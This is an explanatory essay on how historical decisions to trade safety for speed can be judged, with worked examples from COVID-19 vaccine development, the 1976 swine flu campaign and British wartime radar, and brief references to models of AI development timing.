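# Did taking risks for speed in a crisis pay off? How past cases have been judged

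## What a speed-for-safety trade is and how it can be judged afterwards

In 2020 the United States government set up Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to manufacture COVID-19 vaccines while the trials were still running. Americans began receiving the vaccines before the end of the year. In the late 1940s the Soviet Union was rushing to build an atomic bomb, and it ran its first plutonium plant, Mayak in the southern Urals, with so little protection that thousands of workers received high doses of radiation and villagers downstream drank river water containing the plant's waste.

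A speed-for-safety trade is a decision to accept more danger of harm in order to have a technology sooner. Governments have made such trades mainly in wars, pandemics and arms races, where delay was also dangerous. People then cite the results as lessons for the next emergency, and lately in the argument over how fast to build advanced AI. It is hard to say whether any one of these trades paid off because, although there are usually records of the harm, nobody ran the slower, safer programme that might have replaced the hasty one.

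### Other ways of buying speed

Most ways of finishing early sacrifice something other than safety. Project managers "crash" a schedule by putting more people, or longer hours, on the tasks that hold up everything else, which costs more money and can tire staff. In an example from Cleveland State University's *Chapter 8. Resource Management*, extra resources on three activities shorten a job from 12 days to 8, at a higher price. A designer can also accept lower performance, such as a shorter range for an aircraft, to deliver early.

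Fast tracking, which means overlapping steps that would normally follow one another, such as design and construction, is closer to a speed-for-safety trade. *Mission possible*, from the Project Management Institute, warns that it often leads to rework and usually increases risk. That risk may still be purely financial, whereas a speed-for-safety trade raises somebody's chance of injury or death. Operation Warp Speed was largely a financial bet, since the government could throw away the doses of a vaccine that failed. Overtime is a speed-for-safety trade when it means a tired person is running a reactor.

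In a weak sense, everybody makes this kind of trade all the time. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2013) calls it the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off and says that people and organisations practically always balance time spent preparing a task against time spent doing it. The historical cases are larger, and in most of them someone in authority chose the danger for people who had no say.

### Judging the decision and judging the result

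An ex ante judgment evaluates a decision using only what could have been known when it was made, while an ex post judgment uses what happened afterwards. The two can differ when luck affects the result, and philosophers have argued for decades about which should count.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) sets out the case for ignoring results. The case rests on the Control Principle, which holds that people can be morally assessed only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. If two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in the road ahead, the two deserve the same blame. By the same reasoning, officials who take a sensible gamble and lose have done no worse than officials who take it and win. Few people apply this principle consistently. American criminal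 law, for example, generally punishes murder more heavily than attempted murder, even when the intended victim survived because they happened to trip at the right moment.

Bernard Williams, one of the two philosophers who started the modern debate, argued for judging by results. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family for Tahiti without knowing whether he has the talent to become great. Williams held that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, which adds that not every success justifies the choice. His argument depends on nobody being able to foresee how the painting would go. Governments seldom face that much uncertainty. They usually have some idea of how often a process fails and how many people a month's delay would hurt, so an ex ante judgment can be based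 on whether they used that information.

The ex ante verdict therefore seems fairer for assigning praise and blame. Whether the risk paid off is an ex post question, which is also legitimate. But people can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it (hindsight bias) and to rate the same decision as better when it happened to turn out well (outcome bias).

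### Compared with what?

Either kind of verdict needs a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the decision been different. *Counterfactuals* (2020), guidance from the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises the British government's impact assessments, shows how much the choice of counterfactual can affect the result. Officials at first credited a set of European aviation rules with a benefit of £9 billion, because they compared the rules with a world in which every other EU country applied them and Britain did not, so that British aircraft stayed on the ground. The revised assessment compared them with a world in which the rules did not exist.

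A rushed technology should normally be compared with what would have happened if the programme had gone more slowly, not with a world that never got the technology. The same thing would have arrived later, or some substitute would have done part of the job. The economic historian Robert Fogel made this point about American railroads. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* recounts how he simulated the canals that Americans would have built without railroads and asked what transport on them would have cost.

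The estimated benefit of a vaccine can differ greatly depending on whether the comparison is with no vaccine or with the same vaccine at a different time. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in its first year, compared with a world without vaccines. Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, came closer to measuring the benefit of speed. They modelled the same roll-out starting 232 days earlier and estimated that it would have averted a further 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021. Because that earlier start did not happen, even this figure does not estimate what the actual hurry achieved. A Brazilian analysis of people over 60, *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19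 vaccination programme*, made both comparisons. It estimated that vaccination saved more than 58,000 lives in seven months and that an earlier start would have saved another 47,000.

There can also be more than one reasonable counterfactual of the "later" or "sooner" kind, because people might have used the time differently. The figure of 8.33 million is based on the assumption that governments would have kept their restrictions exactly as they were. If they had used the early vaccine to reopen early, Barnsley and colleagues estimate that 5.76 million deaths would have been averted, with 12,600 fewer days of restrictions summed over all countries.

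A starker case comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch an AI far more capable than any human. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if such an AI cured ageing. Compared with never launching, launching at once then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that the AI kills everyone is below 97 percent. The case for launching at once is much weaker when the alternative is to launch later, after more safety work. If the starting risk is high, the best course in the model is usually to wait, typically for some years.

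Delaying a technology makes it safer only if someone uses the extra time to work on safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI development, a month of delay is valuable mainly because safety research advances during it. A historian who assumes that a more careful alternative existed should be able to say how the extra months would have been used, for example on more tests, thicker shielding or a better steel.

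### A simple account

The pieces fit into one line of arithmetic:

net value = v × (s − pD) − H

Here v is the benefit per month of earlier arrival, s is the number of months saved, p is the chance of an accident that stops the programme, D is the length of that stoppage (the stand-down) in months, and H is the expected direct harm. Both p and H should include only what haste adds, since careful programmes have accidents too.

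Suppose a government can have a medicine three months early by skipping some checks, and each month gained saves 1,000 lives. Skipping the checks is expected to kill 500 people directly, and it also brings a 5 percent chance of an accident that halts everything for 20 months. The expected delay from accidents is 0.05 × 20, or one month, so the expected gain is two months, or 2,000 lives. Subtracting the 500 direct deaths leaves an expected net gain of 1,500 lives.

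No single history will show that figure. Here H is a fixed loss of 500 lives. In 95 worlds out of 100 there is no accident, and the decision saves a net 3,000 − 500 = 2,500 lives. In the other five, the medicine arrives 17 months later than it would have with all the checks, and the decision loses 17,000 + 500 = 17,500 lives. The average over the 100 worlds is still a gain of 1,500 lives, but a historian sees only one of those worlds, where the decision looks like either a clear success or a disaster.

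If p rises to 20 percent and nothing else changes, the gamble becomes a bad one. The expected delay is four months, more than the three saved, and the expected result is a loss of 1,500 lives. Yet it would still succeed 80 times out of 100, with the same visible gain of 2,500 lives as the good gamble. A single success is only about 1.2 times as likely under the good gamble as under the bad one (95 percent against 80), so it is weak evidence of which one the government took. The break-even point is a p of 12.5 percent. Judging whether a real decision fell above or below that point requires evidence about p itself, from failure rates, test records or near misses.

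The months saved are also easy to overstate. In the calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cutting the share of effort that goes to research from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival by only about four months, from 18 months to 22.1, because a slower lab has more computing power when it reaches the later stages. Something similar may hold for older technologies whenever suppliers, tools or rival projects improve in the meantime, which would make s smaller than the pace of a crash programme suggests.

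### What the formula leaves out

It treats every month as worth the same. The 8.33 million deaths in the global vaccine model work out at roughly 1.1 million a month, but that average covers both quiet months and terrible ones. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* estimated that a more optimistic roll-out, beginning 30 days earlier, could have prevented about 31,700 deaths in Rio de Janeiro alone. In war, the value of a month can vary even more. A weapon that could have decided a battle may be useless if it arrives a week after the fighting, and a further year's delay would then do no more harm.

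The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Bioethics Today's *The value of lives lost and extended* discusses a calculation by two Chicago economists about faster drug review in the United States. They weighed a benefit of $18 billion to $31 billion against 55,600 lost life-years, which they valued at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, and concluded that the programme was worth it. The article objects that this trades some people's life-years for other people's. A positive total does not show whether the people harmed knew of the trade, agreed to it or got anything from it. The same objection applies to the harm done to plutonium workers and river villagers at Mayak, however much the bomb was worth to the Soviet state.

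Finally, an accident can close a field for good or kill everyone, in which case work never resumes and D has no finite value. The answer then depends heavily on who counts. Bostrom reaches his 97 percent by considering only people alive today. He notes his earlier result that, if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. No such loss occurred in any of the historical cases, which limits what we can learn from them about it.

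### Four possible verdicts

| Verdict | Time saved overall | What the time was worth | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive benefit | Yes | A gain that a later arrival would have lost | Smaller than the gain |
| Benefit with avoidable harm | Yes | Something of value | Part of it bought no time |
| Pure loss | Yes | Nothing | Real |
| False trade-off | None | Nothing to count | Whatever occurred was for nothing |

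In a false trade-off, care and speed did not conflict, so cutting safety saved no time overall. Often this becomes clear only at the end, once the stand-down or repairs have used up the months gained. With the numbers above, the same decision would be judged a benefit in 95 worlds and a false trade-off in five. Judged in advance, it would be a false trade-off in expectation once p reached 15 percent, where pD equals s.

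The two kinds of benefit are harder to separate, because a programme combines many shortcuts. One may have saved months, while another that caused most of the injuries may have saved only a few hours. A government can therefore succeed in time and still have hurt people needlessly. Where the records allow, each dropped precaution should be judged separately.

### What the evidence can measure

The usual way to measure a policy's effect is to compare people who got it with similar people who did not. The UK Government's evaluation guidance, the *Magenta Book* (2026), prefers such control groups where they are available. A war or pandemic cannot be rerun to test a different decision, so other methods are needed. These include simulated counterfactuals, which according to the guidance are only as strong as their inputs and logic, and case studies, which can be detailed but are difficult to generalise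 from.

The main historical cases provide evidence about different parts of the calculation. Epidemiological models of vaccination estimate v. Military records of radar and aircraft production give dates, which allow rough estimates of s and of what the time was worth. The fracture statistics of the American Liberty ships provide evidence about p, and inquiries into spaceflight accidents provide evidence about both p and D. Medical and ecological studies of Mayak and the insecticide DDT provide evidence about H. The American and Soviet nuclear submarine fleets come closest to a control group, because the two navies built the same kind of machine in the same decades and under the same rivalry, but took different amounts of care.

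## Epidemiological models of vaccine speed in 2020 and 1976

The benefit of each month gained, v, is easiest to estimate for COVID-19 vaccines, because epidemiologists already had models of the disease and could rerun them without the vaccine or with vaccination starting on a different date. In 1976, American officials also rushed to vaccinate the whole country, against swine flu, but the epidemic they feared never came.

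### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more, partly because each stage of development costs more than the last, so companies wait for the results of one stage before paying for the next. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, describes how the American programme, which began in May 2020, paid companies to start the next stage without waiting for those results.

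Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccine candidates built on three technologies. Suppose each had a 30 percent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 percent. The real candidates were less independent, because they all targeted the same viral protein. Still, a developer who tried them one at a time could have lost years on failures. Four of the six eventually won clearance from American regulators.

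The programme also overlapped the trial phases. A vaccine normally goes through a small phase 1 trial, which looks at doses and immediate reactions, then a larger phase 2 trial, and then a phase 3 trial in which tens of thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a placebo. Officials were helping companies prepare for phase 3 while the companies were still submitting their phase 1 applications. They also enlarged the phase 3 trials. A phase 3 trial can produce a result once enough volunteers have caught the disease. Pfizer's final analysis, for example, rested on 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. Doubling the number of volunteers costs more, but it roughly halves the wait for those cases and doubles the number of people in whom a side effect could show up.

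Finally, the government paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked. D'Souza and colleagues compare this to the Manhattan Project, which built large plants for three ways of enriching uranium before it finished testing any of them. A wrong guess meant waste. In early 2021, workers at a Baltimore plant run by the contractor Emergent BioSolutions contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, spoiling about 15 million doses. Quality checks caught the batch before it reached anyone, so the country lost money and supply, but nobody was hurt.

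The programme was easy to justify financially. It cost about $18 billion, and D'Souza and colleagues cite forecasts that put the pandemic's cost to the United States at $26 billion a day, so ending the pandemic one day sooner would have more than covered the programme's cost.

The number of months Operation Warp Speed saved is harder to estimate. Without it, some vaccine would probably have arrived within months of the actual date, though in smaller quantities. Scientists had spent the previous decade working on coronaviruses and on messenger RNA (mRNA), the genetic instructions that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines carry. Pfizer took a large advance order from the programme but no money for development, and Britain began using Pfizer's vaccine a few days before the United States did. D'Souza and colleagues write that the programme cut a ten-year timeline to ten months, but ten years is the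 wrong comparison. Even with Warp Speed, supply lagged behind vaccine development. Pfizer and Moderna had contracts for 400 million doses by March 2021, and by the end of January Americans had received only 63 million.

### The safety risk that remained

Before it would authorize a vaccine for emergency use, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. A normal licence requires about six months of follow-up. The agency chose two months because most serious reactions to vaccines begin within six weeks.

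The trials' size limited their ability to detect rare harms more than their length did. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial. If none of n people suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence), which here is about 1 in 7,000. A rarer harm will usually become apparent only in mass use, however long the trial lasts.

The mRNA Covid vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men after the second dose. In 2021, American surveillance found about 106 cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine among boys aged 16 and 17, the worst-affected group. More recent rates are lower. The labels the FDA revised in 2025 list about 8 cases of myocarditis or inflammation of the sac around the heart per million doses for people under 65, and about 27 per million for males aged 12 to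 24.

Most people who develop myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine recover. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an article by the physician Jake Scott, collects the follow-up studies. Among 333 young patients at 38 American hospitals, none died of heart problems or needed a transplant, although 60 percent of those who had a second scan still showed abnormal heart tissue. In a French study of people hospitalized with myocarditis, 0.2 percent of those who developed it after vaccination died over the next 18 months, compared with 1.3 percent of those who developed it after COVID-19. PolitiFact cites a 2022 study that estimated that the risk of myocarditis was seven times higher after infection than after an mRNA vaccine. In English records, however, men under 40 had more myocarditis after a second Moderna dose than after infection.

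The Johnson & Johnson vaccine caused a rare combination of blood clots and low platelets. One volunteer in the company's trial developed such a clot in 2020, and the company paused the trial, but one case was not enough to establish that the vaccine was responsible. Regulators paused use of the vaccine in April 2021 after six cases in nearly seven million doses. By March 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases, a little over three per million doses, and nine of them were fatal. The FDA then restricted the vaccine, which left the American market in 2023.

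H should include only the harm that haste added, which was probably small. Four more months of watching the same volunteers would most likely have revealed neither problem. With a slower roll-out to the young, fewer of them would have been vaccinated before doctors recognised the risk of myocarditis in the spring of 2021, so haste did add some harm.

### How modellers count deaths that did not happen

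Watson and colleagues fitted a model of infection and immunity to each country's death figures to estimate the transmission rate on every date, meaning the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. They then ran the model again with the same transmission rates but without vaccines, and counted the extra deaths in this second run as the deaths that vaccination averted.

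The estimate of 14.4 million is based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths. Many countries miss a large share of these deaths, so the researchers also used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number. That raised the estimate to 19.8 million lives saved. About four-fifths of those people were saved by their own vaccination and the rest by indirect effects, such as slower spread of the virus and less crowded hospitals.

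The model's weak point is its assumption that the transmission rate would have been the same without vaccines. Without them, people would probably have stayed at home more in 2021 and governments would probably have imposed more closures. Watson and colleagues did not adjust for this because they thought it too hard to predict. The effect of vaccines also depends heavily on local timing. *Estimating behavioural relaxation induced by COVID-19 vaccines in the first months* applied the same method to four places and found that vaccines had reduced deaths by about 1 percent in London, 10 percent in British Columbia, 16 percent in Lombardy and 51 percent in São Paulo.

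Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved*, calculated the number of lives saved without using a transmission model. For each age group, they multiplied four numbers: the people vaccinated, the share of them who would otherwise have caught the virus, the share of those infections that would have been fatal, and the vaccine's effectiveness against death. If a million old people are vaccinated, 20 percent of them would otherwise have been infected, 2 percent of those infections would have been fatal, and the vaccine prevents 75 percent of deaths, then it saves 3,000 lives. If 60 percent would have been infected, it saves 9,000.

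Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that vaccination averted 2.5 million deaths up to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. Their disagreement with Watson and colleagues is wider than it looks because the two estimates cover different periods. Ioannidis and colleagues attribute 57 percent of the benefit to the Omicron period, which began in late 2021. That leaves about 1.1 million deaths averted before Omicron, roughly the same months for which Watson and colleagues estimated 14.4 or 19.8 million.

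Much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how many people would have been infected without vaccines, which nobody can observe. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that only 20 percent of vaccinated people would otherwise have caught the virus by November 2021, whereas the virus spreads much further in a model that removes the vaccines and holds behaviour fixed. They also used lower fatality rates and lower vaccine effectiveness, and they left out indirect protection. The larger estimates seem more likely to be too high than too low, since people change their behaviour when deaths rise, while leaving out indirect protection pushes the smaller estimate down.

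This uncertainty also affects an estimate of the financial return. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) compares the $79.4 billion cost of developing and delivering the vaccines with their benefits and finds a return of about $60 to $809 per dollar. The range is wide mainly because the paper values health in two ways, by what people will pay to reduce their risk of death and by what health systems could have achieved with the same money. The number of lives saved comes from the model of Watson and colleagues. Replacing its 19.8 million deaths averted with 1.1 million would cut the benefit about eighteenfold and reduce the lowest return to roughly $3 per dollar. This crude calculation suggests that the vaccines were worth their cost even on the lower figure.

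All these studies compare vaccines with no vaccines. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate, based on the same comparison, that the programme's vaccines averted 235,000 deaths in the United States in ten months. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that rapid development was an excellent investment, but they do not estimate what a slower programme would have achieved.

### Moving the date

The 100 Days Mission is a plan from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that pays for vaccine development, to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of the discovery of a new threat. Barnsley and colleagues estimated the 8.33 million additional deaths averted by modelling vaccination that starts on 20 April 2020, 100 days after scientists published the virus's genome.

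The modeled gain is very uneven. About 4.8 million of those deaths were in lower-middle-income countries such as India, where the Delta variant arrived before most people had a vaccine. In high-income countries, having vaccines 232 days sooner would have prevented only 1.33 million deaths, or about 175,000 for each month gained, compared with the estimated 8 million that vaccines prevented there on their actual schedule. More factories and fairer distribution would have raised the worldwide total to 11 million.

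CEPI paid for the study, though the researchers kept control of its design. A larger concern is that the model doesn't account for safety risks. Pfizer and Moderna only began their phase 3 trials in July 2020, so starting vaccination in April would have required either much better preparation or skipping those trials. The 8.33 million is therefore an estimate of the benefit of earlier vaccination, before subtracting any harm from going faster.

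The two Brazilian studies concern a delay that had no safety benefit. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* attributes the slow start partly to the federal government, which rejected Pfizer's vaccine in mid-2020. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* estimated the lives lost to the delay by comparing people over 60 with people in their twenties, whom Brazil vaccinated later, and tracking how the gap in deaths narrowed as the older group got its doses. The estimate of 47,000 further lives saved assumes a start eight weeks earlier. A start four weeks earlier would have saved about 23,000. Both estimates are low because they ignore any effect of vaccination on the spread of the virus.

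The figure of roughly 31,700 avoidable deaths in the state of Rio de Janeiro combines the effects of starting vaccination 30 days earlier and carrying it out 25 percent faster. The faster pace alone would have prevented nearly 19,000 of them. The study also modelled a later start, which is a closer test of whether the actual hurry was worthwhile. With a slow roll-out, a 30-day delay raises deaths in the model from about 99,000 to 329,000. It is plausible that a delay would increase deaths, but the size of the increase is hard to believe, since 329,000 deaths would be 1.9 percent of the state's population. The estimate is probably so high because the model's formula for transmission includes a term that grows exponentially with time, so the epidemic is more severe with each week that vaccination is delayed.

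Even a rough model is enough to judge the benefit in the United States as decisive, in the terms used for these cases. The estimate of 235,000 deaths averted in ten months works out at 23,500 a month. If the true figure were eighteen times smaller, as the sceptical calculation would suggest, it would still be about 1,300 a month. So even if Warp Speed brought the vaccines forward by only one month, it probably saved more than a thousand lives, while the clotting disorder killed nine people.

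### The dispute over child deaths

Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that people aged 60 or over accounted for about 90 percent of the lives saved, so the campaign's overall success does not settle whether vaccinating children was wise. That question caused open conflict at the FDA in late 2025.

On 28 November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, told his staff in a memo that at least ten children had died "after and because of receiving COVID-19 vaccination". The number came from a review of 96 deaths in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a national database that accepts reports from anyone. KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the memo gave no further evidence and that 12 former FDA commissioners criticised its claims. In December the agency told reporters that it was also examining adult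 deaths, according to Bloomberg's *FDA Examines Possible Adult Deaths From Covid Shots in Probe* (2025).

The agency's career staff dated their review 5 December, a week after the memo. The public first saw it in full the following May, attached to Johnson (2026), a letter from the Republican senator Ron Johnson to the health secretary. Medical officers had discussed each of the 96 deaths and assigned it to a World Health Organization category. They classed none as certainly due to the vaccine, two as probably, five as possibly and 62 as unlikely, and they could not assess the other 27. "Possible" means that another explanation may be equally likely. The review's table of contents lists six possible cases instead of five. Five of the seven probable or possible cases involved myocarditis, and the staff recommended that the vaccines' labels mention fatal cases.

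Each side found support in the review. The newsletter Inside Medicine read it as showing that the true number might be zero and was probably between two and five. In the CIDRAP article, Scott argued that the review did not support Prasad's memo. Kopp (2026), in *FDA Spun Autopsy Results to Downplay Covid “Vaccine” Deaths in Kids*, reported that internal emails showed the staff first counting ten deaths and then, within days, cutting the number to seven. They dropped two of the cases partly because the child had tested positive for parvovirus, which can also inflame the heart. James Gill, a pathologist who autopsied two teenage boys who died after vaccination, called this a "red herring" because about half of the population carries traces of that virus. Kopp also reported that the FDA had never made the recommended label change. The argument continues, and KFIZ's *Chairman Johnson Releases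 Internal FDA Memo on COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths* (2026) reports that the senator published another internal memo on 20 November and asked for more records.

Gill's objection deserves weight, and it could move some cases back up the scale. But it does not justify Prasad's wording, because a death that is only possibly related to a vaccine is not known to have been caused by it. A rate is also hard to calculate. Manufacturers had distributed about 138 million doses for American children under 12, but many were never used, and VAERS misses some deaths and includes others that are coincidental. A Korean study in Scott's article has a more reliable denominator. It followed 3.7 million adolescents through 8.1 million doses and found 184 cases of myocarditis or related inflammation and no deaths.

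The benefit for children was small as well. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that people under 20 accounted for 0.01 percent of the lives saved, or about 250 worldwide. This may be too low, since COVID-19 killed well over a thousand children in the United States alone. The benefits and risks of vaccination were much closer for a healthy teenage boy than for his grandparents, so the case for hurrying was weaker. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine for ages 12 to 15 in May 2021 and added a warning about myocarditis in June. Waiting those few weeks would have done little harm. But even ten deaths from vaccination, the number in Prasad's memo, would not change the result for the campaign as a whole.

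### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 an army recruit died of influenza at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Laboratories found that he and several others had caught a swine virus, apparently related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests later suggested that it had infected about 230 soldiers. People under about 50 had little immunity to it. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in hens' eggs, which took months, so David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, argued that the government had to decide by the end of March to have a vaccine by autumn. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

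Officials in 1976 knew that the swine flu virus had spread between people at one army base. They did not know how likely a pandemic was and never put a number on it. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, who investigated the affair for the health secretary in 1978, found that experts' private estimates of the likelihood ran from about 2 to 20 percent. One adviser, Russell Alexander, suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus reappeared. He also wanted to know what evidence would change his colleagues' minds about vaccinating at once. Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that influenza could spread by air travel faster than clinics could give injections.

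The virus did not reappear, even during the southern hemisphere's winter. The campaign went ahead on 1 October, after Congress had accepted legal liability for injuries because insurers would not. In ten weeks about 45 million people, a fifth of Americans, received the vaccine. Doctors then began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, and officials suspended the campaign on 16 December. Later studies found about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases. Around 30 people died. The trials that spring had included several thousand volunteers, far too few to reveal such a risk.

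Since no pandemic came, the time saved was worth nothing, and the campaign was a pure loss.

### Better judgment or better luck

The government's decisions in 1976 and 2020 were more alike than their results. Both times it ordered vaccine before it knew whether the doses would be useful, then gave it to millions of people after trials that could not detect rare harms. Guillain-Barré syndrome affected about 10 people per million in 1976. That rate is higher than the 3 per million for clotting after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and much lower than the 106 per million for myocarditis in the worst-affected group of boys, though Guillain-Barré is usually more serious than myocarditis.

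The obvious difference between 2020 and 1976 is the threat. COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day when vaccination began, whereas swine flu had killed one person, eight months before vaccination began. But an uncertain threat can still justify action. Suppose that in March 1976 the chance of a pandemic was 10 percent, that it would have killed 100,000 Americans, roughly the toll of the 1957 pandemic, and that vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths. The expected benefit is 5,000 lives. At a 2 percent chance, it is still 1,000. Given what officials knew in March, ordering the vaccine was reasonable.

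If a pandemic virus had a 90 percent chance of showing itself again by October, its absence lowered the probability of a pandemic from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent. By then officials also had doses that they could have stored instead of using immediately. Suppose that in a pandemic, vaccinating people in advance would have prevented 50,000 deaths and vaccinating them from a stockpile 25,000. Going ahead at once would then have saved an expected 275 or so more lives, which is 1.1 percent of the difference. That is still more than the 30 or so people who died after vaccination, though several hundred others fell ill. If the stockpile would have prevented 45,000 deaths, the expected gain falls to 55 lives and the case for going ahead becomes very weak. These inputs are guesses, but they show that even the October decision was a closer call than the campaign's reputation suggests.

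The better criticism of 1976 is that officials decided in March both to make the vaccine and to inject it and, as Neustadt and Fineberg complained, set no point at which they would reconsider. This was a real fault, and Alexander had pointed it out at the time. Only making the vaccine was urgent, and doing that early risked money, whereas injecting it risked people's health. Warp Speed separated the two steps by letting companies stockpile doses but not use them until the phase 3 results came in. Still, this difference between the programs is much smaller than the difference between their results, and anyone who already knows that the pandemic never came is likely to judge the officials of 1976 too harshly, which is outcome bias.

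## Military records of British radar and wartime aircraft production

The value of having a weapon a month earlier is harder to estimate than the value of vaccinating people a month earlier, which epidemiologists can model. But armed forces keep detailed records of when equipment arrived, how long people used it and how many of them died. These records are good evidence of the months saved and the harm done.

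### The third-best radar

In January 1935 the British Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether radio waves could destroy an aircraft. He replied that they could not, but might detect one. On 26 February he and his colleague Arnold Wilkins set up a receiver some miles from a BBC transmitter at Daventry and picked up waves reflected from a bomber. A photographic record in Watson-Watt's *British Radar in WW2* shows that by 24 July his team could locate aircraft, including some it had not planned to detect. The first station of the Chain Home network opened at Bawdsey in Suffolk in 1937. About 20 stations were working when war broke out in September 1939.

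Chain Home used radio waves 10 to 13 metres long because engineers already knew how to build powerful transmitters for them. Waves this long need huge aerials, so the stations hung theirs from fixed towers and could not sweep a beam around the sky. Each station sent radio waves across a wide arc in front of it. Operators could usually measure an aircraft's distance to within a mile, but its direction could be wrong by as much as 12 degrees, or more than 12 miles at a distance of 60 miles. The Royal Air Force (RAF) therefore combined distances from neighbouring stations, drawing a circle around each station with the measured distance as its radius and locating the aircraft where the circles crossed. The stations also missed low-flying aircraft and could not follow a raid once it had crossed the coast.

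In his 1959 memoir, Watson-Watt called his approach the "Cult of the Imperfect". He advised giving the forces the third best to go on with, because "the second best comes too late, the best never comes" (quoted in Glueckstein, 2022). He admitted that he had not been conscious of the cult at the time, so the slogan is partly an explanation he came up with after he had succeeded.

Germany's experience does not fit the slogan well, because its Freya radar was not too late. The trade newspaper Engineering News (2016) says that the Germans aimed for "best" rather than "good enough" with Freya, which was smaller and sharper than Chain Home and could rotate. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* puts German radar among the best in the world in 1939. Germany had only a handful of Freyas by then, and no system like the British one for turning radar reports into orders to fighter pilots.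 Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar* credits the speed of the British work jointly to Watson-Watt, to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's scientific committee on air defence, and to Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command during the battle.

In June 1936 Watson-Watt told Winston Churchill, then out of office, that the Air Ministry was delaying radar by trying to speed up its normal procedures when it needed new ones. To the extent that he was right, the ministry could have had the same radar sooner by changing its procedures, without giving anything up.

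### What radar cost in safety

Watson-Watt mostly gave up performance for speed. An imprecise bearing left pilots no worse off than having no radar, unless someone acted on a false bearing.

On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain entered the war, British Spitfires shot down two British Hurricanes and killed one of the pilots, Montague Hulton-Harrop. Pilots came to call it the Battle of Barking Creek. In the usual account, a false report of enemy aircraft sent Hurricanes into the air east of London. A faulty radar station then showed aircraft that were inland, behind it, as if they were approaching from the sea. Controllers sent up more fighters to meet them, and these also appeared as raiders.

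Haste probably contributed to his death, because the RAF was using the network before it had fitted most of its fighters with the device that marks a friendly aircraft's radar echo. But inexperienced pilots and controllers would have made mistakes whenever the war began. This mistake prompted the RAF to fit the devices and improve its procedures ten months before the Battle of Britain.

The worst accident in the British radar programme happened on 7 June 1942, when a Halifax bomber crashed in Herefordshire while testing H2S, a radar that showed bomber crews a picture of the ground below. All 11 people on board died, including Alan Blumlein, one of Britain's leading electronics engineers, and two of his colleagues from the company EMI. Investigators traced the crash to an engine nut that a mechanic had failed to tighten. A valve broke, the engine caught fire, and the fire destroyed the wing.

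A mechanic can leave a nut loose in an unhurried programme too, so it would be wrong to blame all 11 deaths on speed. The decision to put so many of the project's specialists on one aircraft is easier to criticise, because splitting them between flights would probably have delayed the work by only days. The programme hardly paused after the crash, and Bomber Command first used H2S in January 1943, less than eight months later.

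### Did radar decide the Battle of Britain?

From July to October 1940 the German air force tried to defeat Fighter Command so that Germany could invade England or force it to make peace. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* says that radar played a "pivotal role" in stopping it. Adolf Galland, who later commanded Germany's fighters, wrote that radar and the control network had given the British "an extraordinary advantage". *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* calls radar's pivotal role a myth. Churchill wrote that radar gave warning of raids approaching the coast but that the battle was fought "by eye and ear", because observers with field glasses had to track the bombers once they were overland.

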